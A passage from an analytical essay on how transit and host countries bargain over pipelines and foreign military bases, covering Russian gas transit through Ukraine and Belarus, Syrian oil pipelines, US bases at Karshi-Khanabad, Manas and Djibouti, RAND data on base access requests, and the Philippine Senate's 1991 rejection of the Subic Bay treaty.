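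The model may also explain why no settlement lasted. Russia, Belarus, Poland and Slovakia could together earn about 80 percent of the maximum profit without Ukraine. If Ukraine took more than the remaining 20 percent, the other four would do better by leaving it out, and Ukraine's estimated share was close to that limit. In earlier work, the same two economists found that when host states cannot commit to future terms, the hold-up problem gives Russia a reason to build too many expensive pipelines, such as the undersea Nord Stream, and to neglect cheap improvements on a host's territory.

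### Belarus sold its position

Belarus had a similar position on a smaller scale. In April 2002 Gazprom agreed to supply it at Russia's domestic price, about $24 per thousand cubic meters, and to accept a controlling stake in the pipeline company Beltransgaz as payment for Belarus's unpaid bills. Belarus received the discounted gas but did not hand over the stake. Hubert and Ikonnikova estimate that the discount accounted for more than two-thirds of Belarus's gains from transit, and fees for the rest.

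In January 2004 Russia and Belarus again failed to agree on a price, and Gazprom stopped deliveries. Belarus then took gas from the export pipeline, so Russia shut the whole route, cutting off Poland, Germany and its own territory of Kaliningrad. The two sides settled before Western customers were affected, but Russia then focused on avoiding transit countries altogether.

Belarus eventually sold Beltransgaz to Gazprom, half in stages from 2007 and the other half in November 2011, when Belarus also secured a much lower gas price. Nord Stream opened that month. If the model is roughly right, Belarus's bargaining position was losing value, so selling early made sense. But the sale also gave up the means to bargain again. Ukraine kept its pipelines and won good terms in 2019, but now has a large network with no Russian gas to carry. The comparison is imperfect because Belarus's cheap gas also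 reflected its political alliance with Moscow.

Some hosts lacked this bargaining power. Poland had long-term agreements that its courts enforced, and in 2007 the courts protected Gazprom from a 2 percent increase in transit rates. In the model, Poland earns nothing from the existing pipeline because it cannot lawfully stop the gas. Slovakia and the Czech Republic had sold their pipeline sections to Western gas importers, and transit there never became an issue.

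### Syria and the Iraq Petroleum Company

Oil is usually easier to replace than gas, because tankers can bring it from many places. Syria learned this in a 1966 dispute with the Iraq Petroleum Company (IPC), a Western-owned consortium that pumped oil from northern Iraq through Syria to the Mediterranean. A new government in Damascus argued that the company had enlarged the pipeline and lowered its average costs, and so owed Syria a larger share of the profit. The company would discuss higher fees but refused to make back payments, fearing that other governments would demand the same.

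In November 1966, according to Stevens's ESMAP study, Syria increased its charge for loading tankers by 92 percent and its charge for transit by 46 percent, and added a surcharge for past underpayment. The company filled its storage tanks on the coast and stopped pumping. In March 1967 Syria settled on terms the company had offered earlier.

Syria gave way because the oil industry had coped easily with the loss. The company's owners also produced oil elsewhere in the Middle East, where governments were pressing them to produce more, so they welcomed a cutback in Iraq that they could blame on Syria. Their replacement time was close to zero. Syria, however, needed the foreign exchange and risked losing the pipeline for good.

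Syria did much better four years later with Tapline, an American-owned pipeline from Saudi Arabia. In May 1970 a bulldozer ruptured it, and Syria refused to allow repairs without a new agreement. Oil was already short in the Mediterranean, and the closure made the shortage worse. In January 1971 Syria obtained double the transit fees and a lump sum of $9 million. It had used the same method as before, but this time the market had little spare oil within reach. Tapline's owners came to regard the line as marginal as a result, and a later collapse in tanker rates limited what any transit country could charge.

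Iraq's oil took longer to reroute. In 1973 Syria won another increase in fees and the right to buy Iraqi oil cheaply. By 1975 Syria was paying $3.05 a barrel when the market price was $11.85. Iraq had already signed a contract in May 1970 for a pipeline south to the Persian Gulf, which opened in December 1975. In August 1973 it agreed on another through Turkey, which opened in January 1977. Iraq stopped pumping through Syria in March 1976, once the southern line was working. Replacing the Syrian route had taken about five and a half years, and Syria had enjoyed good terms for roughly half of that time.

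### Why transit disputes recur

Stevens traces the trouble to three features of cross-border pipelines: the parties want different things, no court has jurisdiction over all of them, and there is no objective way to divide the profit. A pipeline costs a lot to build and little to run, so its owner will keep it running even after a host has taken most of the revenue. A transit country that uses none of the fuel can lose only its fees, while the exporter and the importer can lose the whole trade. Bad relations between neighbors make this worse but are only part of the explanation. In a later report for Chatham House, Stevens (2009) again stressed the terms on which transit countries are rewarded.

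He also says a host is restrained when it cares about its reputation with foreign investors, faces competition from another route, or uses the fuel itself. Tunisia, which carries Algerian gas to Italy, takes its fee in gas and so has a reason to keep the pipeline full. Jordan and Lebanon, whose refineries ran on Tapline's oil, pressed the pipeline's owners less hard than Syria did. Algeria could ship its gas to Spain in liquid form instead of piping it through Morocco, which limited what Morocco could ask.

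The host's own use of the gas is the weakest of these restraints, judging by Ukraine and Belarus. Both burned large amounts of Russian gas, and for years this made things worse, because every dispute over the price they paid also threatened supplies to the countries downstream. It helped that Tunisia was not also arguing with Algeria over a subsidized price. Stevens acknowledges that his twelve cases are an arbitrary selection, and most cross-border pipelines have run without serious conflict.

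### When the bypass fails

An owner can misjudge replacement time as badly as a host can. Denmark took almost three years to grant Nord Stream 2 a permit. In December 2019, with the pipeline about 94 percent complete, the United States threatened sanctions on the ships laying it, and the Swiss-Dutch contractor Allseas stopped work within a day of President Trump signing the measure. Russia's own vessels were much slower. The EU meanwhile changed its gas law, mainly to target this project. In March 2020, Pirani and colleagues still saw "no serious doubt" that Gazprom would complete the line, and it did in 2021. But Germany suspended the approval process in February 2022, and the pipeline never carried commercial gas.

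Even a direct pipeline depends on the state where it comes ashore. The German government that refused, and that April took control of Gazprom's local subsidiary, had supported the project for years. In September 2022, explosions on the seabed wrecked both lines of the first Nord Stream and one of the two lines of Nord Stream 2. Gazprom also lost the Polish route that year. By 2025, only TurkStream was left of the roughly 115 bcm of bypass capacity Gazprom had in 2020. Ukraine could have asked for a lot in return for transit if European buyers had still wanted the gas.

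A bypass may also give another host the same leverage. This happened to Iraq after it invaded Iran in 1980 and lost its Gulf exports. In February 1981 Turkey asked for more than three times its previous transit fee. Syria closed its reopened pipeline in April 1982 as part of a deal to receive Iranian oil. In response, Iraq built a second line through Turkey for $485 million and pipelines through Saudi Arabia for about $2 billion. At one point Saudi Arabia limited Iraq's exports to 250,000 barrels a day while trying to support the oil price. The last of these lines formally opened in January 1990, and the Saudi route closed that August when Iraq invaded Kuwait.

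Syria is seeking transit business again. Since the Assad regime fell in December 2024, according to Tabler (2026) in *Syria's Pipeline Dream Meets Hard Realities*, supporters have promoted the country as a way for Iraqi and other oil and gas to avoid the Strait of Hormuz, which carried 20 to 25 percent of the world's oil and gas trade before the recent war with Iran. If Iraq used this route, it would again be sending oil through the country that shut its pipeline in 1982.

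## Finding out whether a rival would pay for the site: air bases in Central Asia and Djibouti

A country with a good airfield may attract several foreign powers and can try to make them bid against each other, whereas a pipeline's host usually deals with one exporter.

In the earlier air-base example, the owner paid 100 a year and would have paid up to 160 before moving. A rival's offer of 90 would change nothing, while an offer of 130 would force the owner to match it. At 170 the owner would leave, and the host would have a new tenant, or an empty airfield if the rival was paying only to have the owner gone. So a rival raises the rent the owner pays only when it offers more than the current rent but less than the most the owner would pay.

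The American war in Afghanistan, which began in October 2001, tested whether a rival would pay for a site, in this case two airfields in Central Asia. Russia and China both came to want the Americans out of the region, and both had something to offer the host governments.

### Uzbekistan evicts the Americans

Karshi-Khanabad, or K2, is a Soviet-era air base in Uzbekistan, 90 miles from the Afghan border. Uzbekistan let up to 1,500 American troops use it in return for security guarantees and a promise to target Uzbek militants fighting alongside the Taliban, according to *Uzbekistan’s Closure of the Airbase at Karshi-Khanabad* (Nichol 2006). Either side could end the agreement with 180 days' notice. The lease was free, but the United States paid for fuel and guards and gave Uzbekistan more than $500 million in security assistance after September 2001, according to *Understanding the Impact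 of the K2 Closure* (Marten 2005).

In May 2005 Uzbek security forces fired on demonstrators in the city of Andijan. The government reported 180 deaths, while Western observers estimated 700 to 1,000. *Difficult Engagements* (Cooley 2005) describes how American defense officials at first stopped NATO from calling for an international inquiry because they feared losing the base. The State Department and a group of senators criticized the Uzbek government anyway, and in June Uzbekistan restricted night flights and heavy cargo at the base. On 28 July Andijan refugees flew from Kyrgyzstan to Romania with American support. The next day Uzbekistan gave the United States notice to leave the base.

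Weeks earlier, President Islam Karimov had asked for $168 million to cover his costs at K2, and Marten thinks his threats looked at first like an attempt to get better terms. The United States refused, and he carried them out. By then Russia and China had backed the crackdown, and China had received Karimov as an honored guest and signed a $600 million oil and gas venture with him. Marten suspects that he liked money that came without questions about corruption. Cooley thinks Karimov had watched governments fall in Georgia, Ukraine and Kyrgyzstan and no longer trusted Washington to support his own. If either explanation is right, a higher rent paid openly into the Uzbek budget would probably not have kept the base open.

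Replacing K2 took little time. Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had toured the region just before the notice and won promises from Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan that the Americans could keep using airfields there. "We'll be fine," he said, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Uzbekistan Terminates U.S. Base Agreement*. Operations at K2 ended on 21 November, 115 days after the notice, and moved to Manas in Kyrgyzstan and Bagram in Afghanistan. Marten found no good substitute for K2 as a place to transfer supplies from aircraft to trucks, which could reach parts of northern Afghanistan in winter. After the closure, more heavy cargo had to go by air. The Defense Department maintained that the closure did not markedly affect the war.

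Instead of the $168 million, Uzbekistan received $23 million that the Pentagon had already planned to pay for past use of the base. Karimov had also weakened his position with Russia and China. He had been playing them and the United States off against each other, and Marten points out that he now had only Russia and China to turn to for security. He still let German troops stay at a small base at Termez, under an agreement Germany signed that December.

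### Manas, from $2 million to $60 million

The eviction helped Kyrgyzstan by leaving the United States with fewer alternatives to Manas International Airport, near the capital, Bishkek. The United States had been renting part of the airport since December 2001 for about $2 million a year. Kurmanbek Bakiyev, who had become president after a revolution that spring, demanded $200 million a year. By June 2006 Kyrgyz officials were hinting that they would accept as little as $15 million if aid and investment came with it, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. In July the two sides agreed on $17.4 million a year, and the United States promised $150 million in assistance over the next year. Bakiyev's government was disappointed to learn that the Americans counted programs like the Peace Corps toward the $150 million.

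The rent had risen almost ninefold before Russia made its large offers. The loss of K2 probably explains much of the increase, because it left the Americans with worse alternatives to Manas.

The real auction for Manas came in 2009, when Bakiyev met Russia's president, Dmitri Medvedev, in Moscow on 3 February and announced that he would close the base. *Kyrgyzstan and the Status of the U.S. Manas Airbase* (Nichol, 2009) reports that at the same meeting Medvedev promised $1.7 billion for a dam and power station and $450 million to support the Kyrgyz budget, and Russia agreed to cancel a $180 million debt in exchange for some properties. A press report quoted in *Manas*, a Duck of Minerva blog post from that month, gave the offer as $2 billion in loans, $150 million in aid and the debt relief. The press report listed the dam separately, but if the loans included it, both accounts total $2.33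 billion. Most officials denied that the aid depended on closing the base, though Kyrgyzstan's ambassador in Washington reportedly acknowledged that the aid had influenced the decision.

The Kyrgyz parliament voted for closure on 19 February, which gave the Americans until late August to leave. In 2008 aircraft from Manas had flown about 20 percent of all refueling missions over Afghanistan, and more than 170,000 troops had passed through the base. President Obama had just ordered up to 17,000 more troops to the war. Even so, Defense Secretary Robert Gates called Manas "important, but it's not irreplaceable". He was willing to consider paying somewhat more, but not an exorbitant amount. Richard Myers, a retired general, suggested flying the refueling missions from Turkey or elsewhere in the Middle East, at a higher cost.

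In June the United States agreed to pay $60 million a year, and Kyrgyzstan let U.S. forces stay. The base became a "transit center", with stricter conditions for American personnel. The deal also listed $117 million for airport improvements, economic development and programs against drugs and terrorism, but the U.S. government had already approved or requested that money. Kyrgyzstan therefore gained about $43 million a year in new money from the closure order.

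Kyrgyzstan might have settled for less. *Mystery at Manas* (2010), a report by the majority staff of the House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform, found that Erkin Bekbolotov, a fuel contractor, had carried messages between the Pentagon and the president's son, Maksim Bakiyev. According to Bekbolotov, the son said early on that the government could be satisfied with $35 million a year, a change in the base's status and less legal immunity for soldiers off the base. If so, the final rent was $25 million a year higher than necessary.

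### What the Russian offer was worth

Russia's offer had a face value equal to 39 years of the new American rent. But nearly three-quarters of the money was for an unbuilt dam, and Russia could withhold that part at any stage. Such a promise is worth much less than rent paid every year. The offer could still help Bakiyev raise the rent as long as Washington believed he might accept it.

Cooley, writing about the base's closure in 2013, says Bakiyev renegotiated with the Americans after receiving "an initial payment from Moscow". Both sides had paid him, though he could hardly expect them to do so again. Russia later put a heavy tariff on fuel for Kyrgyzstan. Some analysts think the tariff and hostile coverage in the Russian media helped cause Bakiyev's overthrow in April 2010.

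A rival's announcement is therefore poor evidence of what a site would fetch. Better evidence includes how much money the rival has transferred, when the rest is due, and what it could take back.

The American base at Manas eventually closed, as Russia had wanted. Almazbek Atambayev won the presidency in late 2011 after campaigning to remove it. According to The Diplomat's *Kyrgyzstan-US Relations* (2024), Russia agreed in 2012 to write off more than $500 million of Kyrgyz debt and offered membership in its economic union, which would make it easier for Kyrgyz migrants to work in Russia. The Kyrgyz parliament voted in 2013 to end the lease, a few days after President Putin visited. The Americans moved most of the work to Romania and left in 2014. According to the introduction to Cooley's article, two factors weighed equally in their decision: the cost of Manas, and a reduced need for it because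 the military now expected to scrap or destroy more of its equipment on the spot.

Russia did not need the runway at Manas, because it had operated its own base at Kant, some 40 kilometers to the east, since 2003. It was paying for the Americans to leave, and once they did, Manas had no military tenant. Kyrgyzstan gave up $60 million a year and a fee that The Diplomat puts at $7,000 per flight. This may not have been a bad bargain, since the debt relief alone was worth more than eight years' rent and the Americans would not have stayed forever. But Kyrgyzstan could no longer use the base to make two great powers compete.

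### How much of the money reached the state

The rent was only part of what the Americans spent at Manas. The Air Force put the base's contribution to the Kyrgyz economy at more than $64 million in fiscal year 2008. Of this, $17.4 million was the lease payment, $22.5 million covered airport operations and other land fees, and about $24 million went to local contracts and charity.

Fuel was a much bigger business, with contracts worth about $1.86 billion between 2001 and 2011, according to the House investigators. Most of the contracts were with two related companies, Red Star and Mina. Under President Askar Akayev, who ruled until 2005, the airport authority allowed only two firms to supply fuel. Akayev's son controlled one and his son-in-law the other, and the Pentagon's contract required Red Star to work through them. Between 2003 and 2005, Red Star paid the son's firm $87 million and the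 son-in-law's $32 million.

These figures are sales before subtracting the cost of the fuel, so they don't show what the family earned. But even a 10 percent profit would have been about $12 million, twice the rent for those three years. According to The Diplomat, the son also owned the airport, which collected the lease payments and landing fees.

The evidence against the Bakiyevs is weaker. The Diplomat states that the family was making $8 million a month from fuel sales by 2010. The New Republic's *How the US Could Have Avoided a P.R. Crisis in Kyrgyzstan* traces this figure to officials of the government that replaced them. The House investigators reviewed about 250,000 pages of company documents and found no credible evidence of financial links between the contractors and the Bakiyevs, but they did not conduct an audit that could trace every payment.

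Opposition leaders cited corruption at the base as a reason for overthrowing both presidents. In Foreign Policy's *Manas Hysteria* (2010), Cooley warned that paying off the Kyrgyz was a short-term solution that would backfire. Corruption also makes it harder to estimate a host's price. If a ruler's relatives earn more from the base than the treasury does, he has personal reasons to keep it open, and his successor has reasons to denounce it.

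### Kyrgyz politics or Russian pressure

In a memo for PONARS Eurasia, a network of scholars, Cooley attributed the rent dispute of 2005 and 2006 primarily to the troubled transition from Akayev's rule. Most commentators blamed Russia's return to Central Asia. Cooley's explanation fits his wider argument that new democracies often reopen a dictator's base agreements. *Kyrgystan's Sharp Turn Toward Moscow*, in The Moscow Times, similarly pointed to Kyrgyzstan's internal politics to explain the 2009 closure order.

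Cooley's explanation fits the earlier dispute well. Bakiyev had just replaced an unpopular president, the investigation into Akayev's fuel firms was under way, and the demand for $200 million came well before Russia's large offers. The explanation fits the February 2009 announcement less well. According to another PONARS Eurasia memo, there had been no domestic debate about closing the base beforehand, and the 2006 agreement had seemed to settle the matter. Bakiyev announced the closure in Moscow on the day Russia promised him the money.

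Domestic politics probably mattered again that June. Bakiyev faced an election in July, the economic crisis was sending migrant workers home from Russia, and a higher rent would help him. For 2013, Cooley gives weight to both causes: the base's reputation, which never recovered from its association with Bakiyev, and a year of growing Russian pressure. The two explanations are more compatible than their supporters' dispute suggests, since Russian money is more tempting to a president who can win votes by closing the base.

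### Djibouti rents to several powers at once

Competition for bases had been much weaker after the Soviet Union collapsed. American security assistance to countries with base agreements fell from $1.5 billion in fiscal year 1992 to $980 million the next year, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *U.S. Base-Rights Payments after the Cold War* (1993). The American withdrawal from the Philippines accounts for part of the drop, so the figures don't isolate the effect of weaker competition.

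Djibouti, a small country at the entrance to the Red Sea, later had many bidders. The United States, France, Italy, Japan and China all have bases there. In 2014 the United States signed a 20-year lease on its base, Camp Lemonnier, for $63 million a year. This made it the most expensive American base abroad, according to *Djibouti's First, But Will it Last?* (Miles and Blankenship, 2016).

China was already financing projects in Djibouti before it announced its own base there in November 2015. Miles and Blankenship count $144 million in Chinese official finance for Djibouti between 2010 and 2013, including commercial lending, compared with a little over $45 million from the United States. A Chinese state-owned company also bought a large stake in the main port in 2014, according to the Hudson Institute.

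Russia's offer to Kyrgyzstan required the Americans to leave, but China did not ask Djibouti to evict anyone, so Djibouti could collect both Chinese money and American rent. The Chinese money was therefore not a substitute for the American lease, but it would keep coming if Djibouti and Washington fell out, so Djibouti could hold out longer.

Miles, who now publishes as Renanah Joyce, and Brian Blankenship went on to study the question systematically in *The Market for Foreign Bases* (2024), which they also discussed for the Cato Institute. They used new data on American bases and compensation in Africa, together with evidence from Djibouti, to test three ways in which competition might raise the price of a base:

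- Denial: the home state pays extra to keep a rival out. In the air-base example, if a rival's presence would cost the owner 50 a year, the owner would pay up to 210 instead of 160 to prevent it.
- Crowding out: a host that already receives the rival's money has less need of the home state's, so the same aid buys less access.
- Information: the host learns from each new bidder what its land is worth and stops undercharging.

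Joyce and Blankenship found that across Africa, China's economic incentives had made American ones less effective at securing access. In Djibouti, leaders raised their demands as more countries sought bases. Joyce and Blankenship attribute this partly to American efforts to limit rivals' access and partly to Djibouti learning its own value. Both happened at once, so we can't tell from one country's history how much each contributed. The African data are also hard to interpret, because governments give aid for many reasons besides bases.

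A host can use information about what others pay without threatening anybody, but it can charge for keeping a rival out only while the rival is still outside. Djibouti gave up much of that advantage by letting China in. By January 2020 General Stephen Townsend, the American commander for Africa, was telling Congress that China threatened American access and influence in the region, as Brookings (2020) reported. Miles and Blankenship had warned that competition could make the United States pay more for worse access.

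Camp Lemonnier in Djibouti is still the only permanent American base in Africa, according to Al Jazeera's *‘Our geography is our oil’*, although Borowicz (2022), in *Port in the Desert*, acknowledges the appeal of moving to a site with cheaper rent and fewer foreign bases. Income from hosting bases has strengthened Djibouti's government, but JICA (2023), Japan's development agency, found that ordinary people, especially the poor, had benefited little.

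The war with Iran that began in February 2026 has made Djibouti's location even more valuable. But the American lease runs until 2034, so to raise the rent before then, Djibouti would have to persuade Washington to reopen the contract.

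## Finding out who in the host state can refuse: base politics and the Philippine Senate vote of 1991

Djibouti's president can decide more or less alone whether to press the United States for a higher rent. In other countries, a parliament or a court may also have to agree to a lease, so a government can sign one that it cannot put into effect.

A legislature's power to veto a lease can raise the rent or end the arrangement. In the air-base example, the host's government would accept any rent above 40, and the owner would pay up to 160. Suppose the lease also needs the approval of a legislature whose decisive member wants at least 120. If the government signs at 100, the legislature will reject the deal, even though all sides would have accepted 130. If the government's negotiators bring up the legislature before signing, and the owner believes them, they may get 130.

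### Why new democracies contest bases

Alexander Cooley, who blamed Kyrgyz politics for much of the trouble at Manas, argues more generally that whether a host turns against a base depends on how well its institutions can hold the government to an agreement and how much the regime relies on the United States. *Access Granted* (Pettyjohn and Kavanagh 2016), a RAND Corporation study for the U.S. Air Force, summarizes the four possible outcomes: the host may accept the base, be indifferent to it, politicize it or contest it. A government that has strong institutions and relies on the United States should accept the base, while one that has weak institutions and relies little on the United States is most likely to contest it.

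Cooley sorts host states' institutions into authoritarian, democratizing and consolidated democratic ones, and he expects the most trouble from democratizing states. Their base agreements usually date from a dictatorship, so voters see them as part of the regime they have just overthrown. Politicians competing for votes for the first time, without strong parties to restrain them, can easily win support by attacking the foreigners. New legislatures and courts also want to show their power. In Greece, where military rule ended in 1974, the American bases dominated relations with Washington for nearly a decade, and successive agreements gave the United States fewer rights for more money.

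Trouble over bases tends to fade as a democracy matures. *Base Politics*, Cooley's 2005 article in Foreign Affairs, uses Spain to illustrate the change. In 1953 the dictator Francisco Franco allowed American bases in return for $226 million in aid. In the late 1980s the Socialist government refused to extend the agreement on Torrejón air base, near Madrid. In 2004 another Socialist government pulled Spain's own troops out of Iraq but still let the United States use the bases at Rota and Morón for the same war. By then the agreement was an ordinary legal commitment managed by civil servants.

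Even terrible incidents may not change such an agreement. Aldrich's (2009) review of Cooley's later book, *Base Politics*, gives two examples. In 1995 three American servicemen abducted and raped a 12-year-old girl on Okinawa, and more than 85,000 people demonstrated against the bases there. In 1998 a Marine aircraft cut a ski-lift cable at Cavalese in Italy and killed 20 people. According to Aldrich, neither tragedy altered the contract with the host. That is a little too strong for Japan, since Pettyjohn and Kavanagh count a 1996 agreement to reduce the number of bases on Okinawa as a direct result of the rape, though tens of thousands of Americans stayed.

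### Whether dictators are worse hosts

Pettyjohn and Kavanagh agree with Cooley about mature democracies but reverse the order of the other two groups, ranking authoritarian states as the least reliable hosts. A dictator can break an agreement without asking anybody, as Saudi Arabia's rulers did in 1962 when they abruptly ended the American lease at Dhahran. The agreement may also end when the dictator is overthrown, as in Libya, where Muammar Qaddafi expelled the Americans from Wheelus Air Base soon after he overthrew the king in 1969. A democratizing state, by contrast, may cause trouble for some years and then sign a new agreement that its citizens regard as legitimate.

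The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because Cooley himself had called nondemocratic regimes "inherently unreliable hosts" in 2005. The 36 hosting arrangements that Pettyjohn and Kavanagh list as examples also provide a rough test of it. The years of hosting below are the last year of each arrangement minus the first.

| Host's regime | Arrangements listed | Ended in eviction | Years of hosting | Years per eviction |
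|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authoritarian | 14 | 6 | 248 | 41 |
| Democratizing | 11 | 4 | 137 | 34 |
| Consolidated democracy | 11 | 2 | 187 | 94 |

Eviction ended 43 percent of arrangements with authoritarian hosts and 36 percent of those with democratizing hosts, but democratizing hosts had the higher rate of evictions per year of hosting. There were so few evictions that moving one from one group to the other could reverse either result. The only large difference is that mature democracies evicted less often, and even that rests on just two evictions, by France and Panama.

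Evictions are also a poor measure of how often hosts contest bases, because Cooley's use of the term includes demands for more money or tighter limits. Of the 49 challenges to American bases that Pettyjohn and Kavanagh count between 1970 and 1990, 33 came from the Philippines, Greece, Turkey, Spain and Portugal. All five passed from authoritarian to elected government during those years. A host in transition seems more likely than a dictatorship to try to renegotiate the terms, though it may be no more likely to evict the Americans.

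### What the host wants from the arrangement

Eviction is more closely associated with the host's motive than with its type of regime. In what Pettyjohn and Kavanagh call a transactional relationship, the host mainly wants money, arms or aid. In a mutual defense relationship, it wants help against an enemy it shares with the United States. In an enduring partnership, the original reason for the American presence is gone, but the host's political elite still thinks the presence worthwhile, as in Germany after the Cold War. In the same list of examples, 9 of the 18 transactional arrangements ended in eviction, compared with 3 of the 14 mutual defense arrangements and none of the 4 enduring partnerships.

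This comparison makes the theory look stronger than it is. No simple measure shows why a government hosts a base, so Pettyjohn and Kavanagh judged motives from the historical record. A host that haggled and then evicted the Americans naturally looks transactional in that record, and one that had already evicted them could never count as an enduring partner. The pattern is probably still real, because a government that wants protection loses more by evicting its protector.

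The full count of peacetime challenges runs to 2014 and covers only changes that the United States did not freely choose. It includes 57 new restrictions, 38 increases in what the United States had to pay, and 17 evictions by 16 countries (Saudi Arabia appears twice). On 18 occasions the United States paid more for fewer rights. Hosts therefore won better terms much more often than they ended the arrangement. It is hard to tell from the count how much they won, because small and large increases in aid count the same.

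### Requests in a crisis, and the ones nobody made

A country may host a base for decades and still object to a particular war. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh therefore separately counted formal American requests to use another country's territory or airspace for a specific operation. They found 1,126 between 1945 and 2013. Hosts granted 1,014 of them (90 percent) in full, restricted 57 and refused 55.

That figure includes disaster relief, which hosts rarely refuse. They approved 77 percent of requests for major combat operations but only 18 of 33 for limited punitive strikes. Pettyjohn and Kavanagh think hosts fear such strikes more because the target survives and may take revenge on whoever helped. Hosts with a big permanent base were no more likely to approve requests overall, though they were more willing to let combat forces operate. How democratic a host was made little difference. Transactional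 hosts approved 81 percent of requests, compared with 97 percent for enduring partners and 91 percent for countries with no peacetime US presence.

The 90 percent figure is also too high because American officials did not ask when they expected a refusal or thought that asking would cause trouble. In 1964 the U.S. Air Force wanted to launch a hostage rescue in the Congo from Wheelus, its base in Libya, which had the fuel and supplies it needed. The State Department was negotiating to keep the base and would not let the Air Force ask Libya. The aircraft used the remote British island of Ascension instead.

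Something similar happened in the Philippines in 1966, when President Lyndon Johnson liked the idea of flying B-52 bombers from there to Vietnam. A senior State Department official thought President Ferdinand Marcos would agree but would want a large payment, and would probably have to get the plan through the Philippine Congress in a "long and bloody fight". The United States never formally asked and turned instead to Thailand, where bombers began flying in 1967 on missions about ten hours shorter than those from Guam. The Philippine Congress had in effect kept the bombers out without a vote, so no refusal appears in the dataset.

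Pettyjohn and Kavanagh searched declassified documents and concluded that it was fairly rare for officials to drop a request because they expected a refusal, but they can't say how rare. If officials dropped one such request for every ten they made, counting those as refusals would lower the approval rate to about 82 percent and roughly triple the number of refusals.

### How hosts answered during the war with Iran

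In the war that began in February 2026, countries that RAND would have expected to say yes refused American requests to use their bases. *Italy turns away Middle East-bound US military aircraft from Sicily stopover* (Kington, 2026) reports that Italy refused in March to let American aircraft stop at the Sigonella air base. The war fell outside the existing base agreements, so the request needed the Italian parliament's approval. Spain would not let the United States fly long-range bomber missions against Iran from Morón, the base it had left open during the Iraq war.

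Britain agreed, and American bombers attacked Iran from the base at Fairford. In October, Haberler's *İran savaşında ABD, hangi Avrupa üslerini kullandı?* (2026) reported that an incident near the base had again drawn attention to Europe's part in the war. Turse's *The U.S. Military Struggles to Protect Its Bases Amid Failing Iran War* (2026) describes American outposts in Jordan, Kuwait and Britain as increasingly vulnerable to attack. According to RAND's evidence, this danger makes hosts reluctant.

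These few answers can't outweigh a count of more than a thousand, especially since the press reports refusals but usually not routine approvals. But they do fit RAND's distinction between keeping a base and using it for a war. That August, *U.S. Expanding B-52 Bomber Capacity At Moron Air Base In Spain* (Altman and Trevithick, 2026) reported that the United States was enlarging the same base that Spain had closed to American bombers. Spain evidently did not lose the base by refusing one operation, though it may not have gained anything either, beyond staying out of the bombing.

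A refusal often leaves the owner with a longer route. In 1986 France and Spain refused to let American aircraft fly over their territory on the way from Britain to bomb Libya. The crews still carried out the raid by flying around the Iberian Peninsula, a 13-hour mission with as many as 12 refuelings for each aircraft.

### The Philippine Senate turns down Subic Bay

By 1991 American forces had been in the Philippines for 93 years. Their two main bases were Clark Air Base and the naval base at Subic Bay, which could repair as many as ten warships at a time. The United States was paying about $481 million a year, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Philippines Vote Perils U.S. Bases*. Until his overthrow in 1986, Marcos had asked for more aid at each renewal, and Washington had paid it and softened its criticism of him.

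His successor, Corazon Aquino, inherited an agreement that was due to expire in September 1991. A new constitution required two-thirds of the Senate to approve any treaty allowing foreign bases after that date. Her government gave notice in May 1990 that it was ending the old agreement and spent 14 months in bitter talks over a new one. The Philippines wanted a shorter stay and more money than the United States would offer.

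In June 1991 Mount Pinatubo erupted and buried Clark in ash. The Americans decided to abandon Clark, which removed a large part of what the Philippines had to sell. The eruption also damaged an economy that was already in trouble. The Los Angeles Times' *The Philippines* reported that, by all accounts, the devastation made Aquino accept the American offer in July.

Her foreign secretary, Raul Manglapus, settled for $203 million a year for Subic over ten years. The American negotiator, Richard Armitage, had come prepared to pay $250 million a year for seven. The settlement was worth more in total, about $2.03 billion against $1.75 billion, only because it let the Americans stay three years longer. Diplomats at the U.S. Embassy applauded Armitage when he walked in after the talks. He said "We did muscle them" when asked whether the Filipinos thought he had.

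The treaty needed votes from 16 of the 23 senators. On 9 September the Senate's foreign relations committee, which included all 23, voted 12 to 11 against it. President George H. W. Bush said the United States had made its best offer and would leave if the Senate refused. Aquino would not trade favors for votes and instead led a march to the Senate, which a foreign diplomat thought only exposed her weakness. On 16 September the senators rejected the treaty, again by 12 to 11, leaving it five votes short.

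American officials admitted afterwards that they had underestimated how much Filipinos disliked the treaty and overestimated the value of Aquino's late support. It is hard to know whether the Senate defied the public. The embassy and Aquino's aides had told reporters about nonexistent polls in which 68, 72 and even 81 percent of Filipinos favored the bases, and one American said, "I made the numbers up."

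The extra $47 million a year might have won some senators over to the treaty, but money was not every opponent's main objection. Teodoro Locsin Jr., a publisher who advised Aquino, wanted to let the Americans stay for five years without paying, because this would give Filipinos the "moral high ground". After the vote, the Senate considered proposals for a stay of two to seven years at Subic. The length of the lease may therefore have mattered more than the rent. Manila had agreed to ten years, although the Americans would have accepted seven.

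The senators' hostility could have helped Manila in July, if its negotiators had persuaded Armitage that a cheap ten-year lease would fail. By September it could only defeat the deal. Washington had little reason to offer better terms, because it had spent five years planning for a possible withdrawal and the Soviet threat that had justified much of the cost was disappearing. Defense Secretary Dick Cheney called the loss of Subic "a management problem" and said more forces would move to Guam, an American territory. Donald Henry, a RAND analyst who had studied the bases, thought the money would be better spent elsewhere.

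Aquino tried to undo the vote. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Aquino Acts to Blunt Rejection of Base Treaty*, her government withdrew its notice of termination, accepted that the Americans would have a year to leave after a new notice, and announced a referendum that would have required three million signatures. She gave up the referendum, and talks on a slower withdrawal failed. Her government gave notice in December 1991, and the last American forces left Subic in November 1992.

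### What the refusal won and lost

The Philippines gave up about $2.15 billion over ten years, including $323 million promised for the first year. (A later report in the same newspaper put the first payment at $363 million.) It also lost the jobs and trade that the bases had brought to central Luzon. It regained two large sites with runways and a deep harbor, which it turned into commercial zones. The vote won no concession from the United States, but most of the senators who cast it were not seeking one. Many senators wanted to end a military presence that had begun with colonial rule, and the vote did so.

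Critics usually say the vote left the country exposed. China occupied Mischief Reef, which the Philippines also claims, a little over two years after the Americans left. The timing suggests a connection, but the mutual defense treaty of 1951 was still in force, and Washington had never promised to defend the reef. An American fleet at Subic might have made China more careful, though the fleet might not have intervened.

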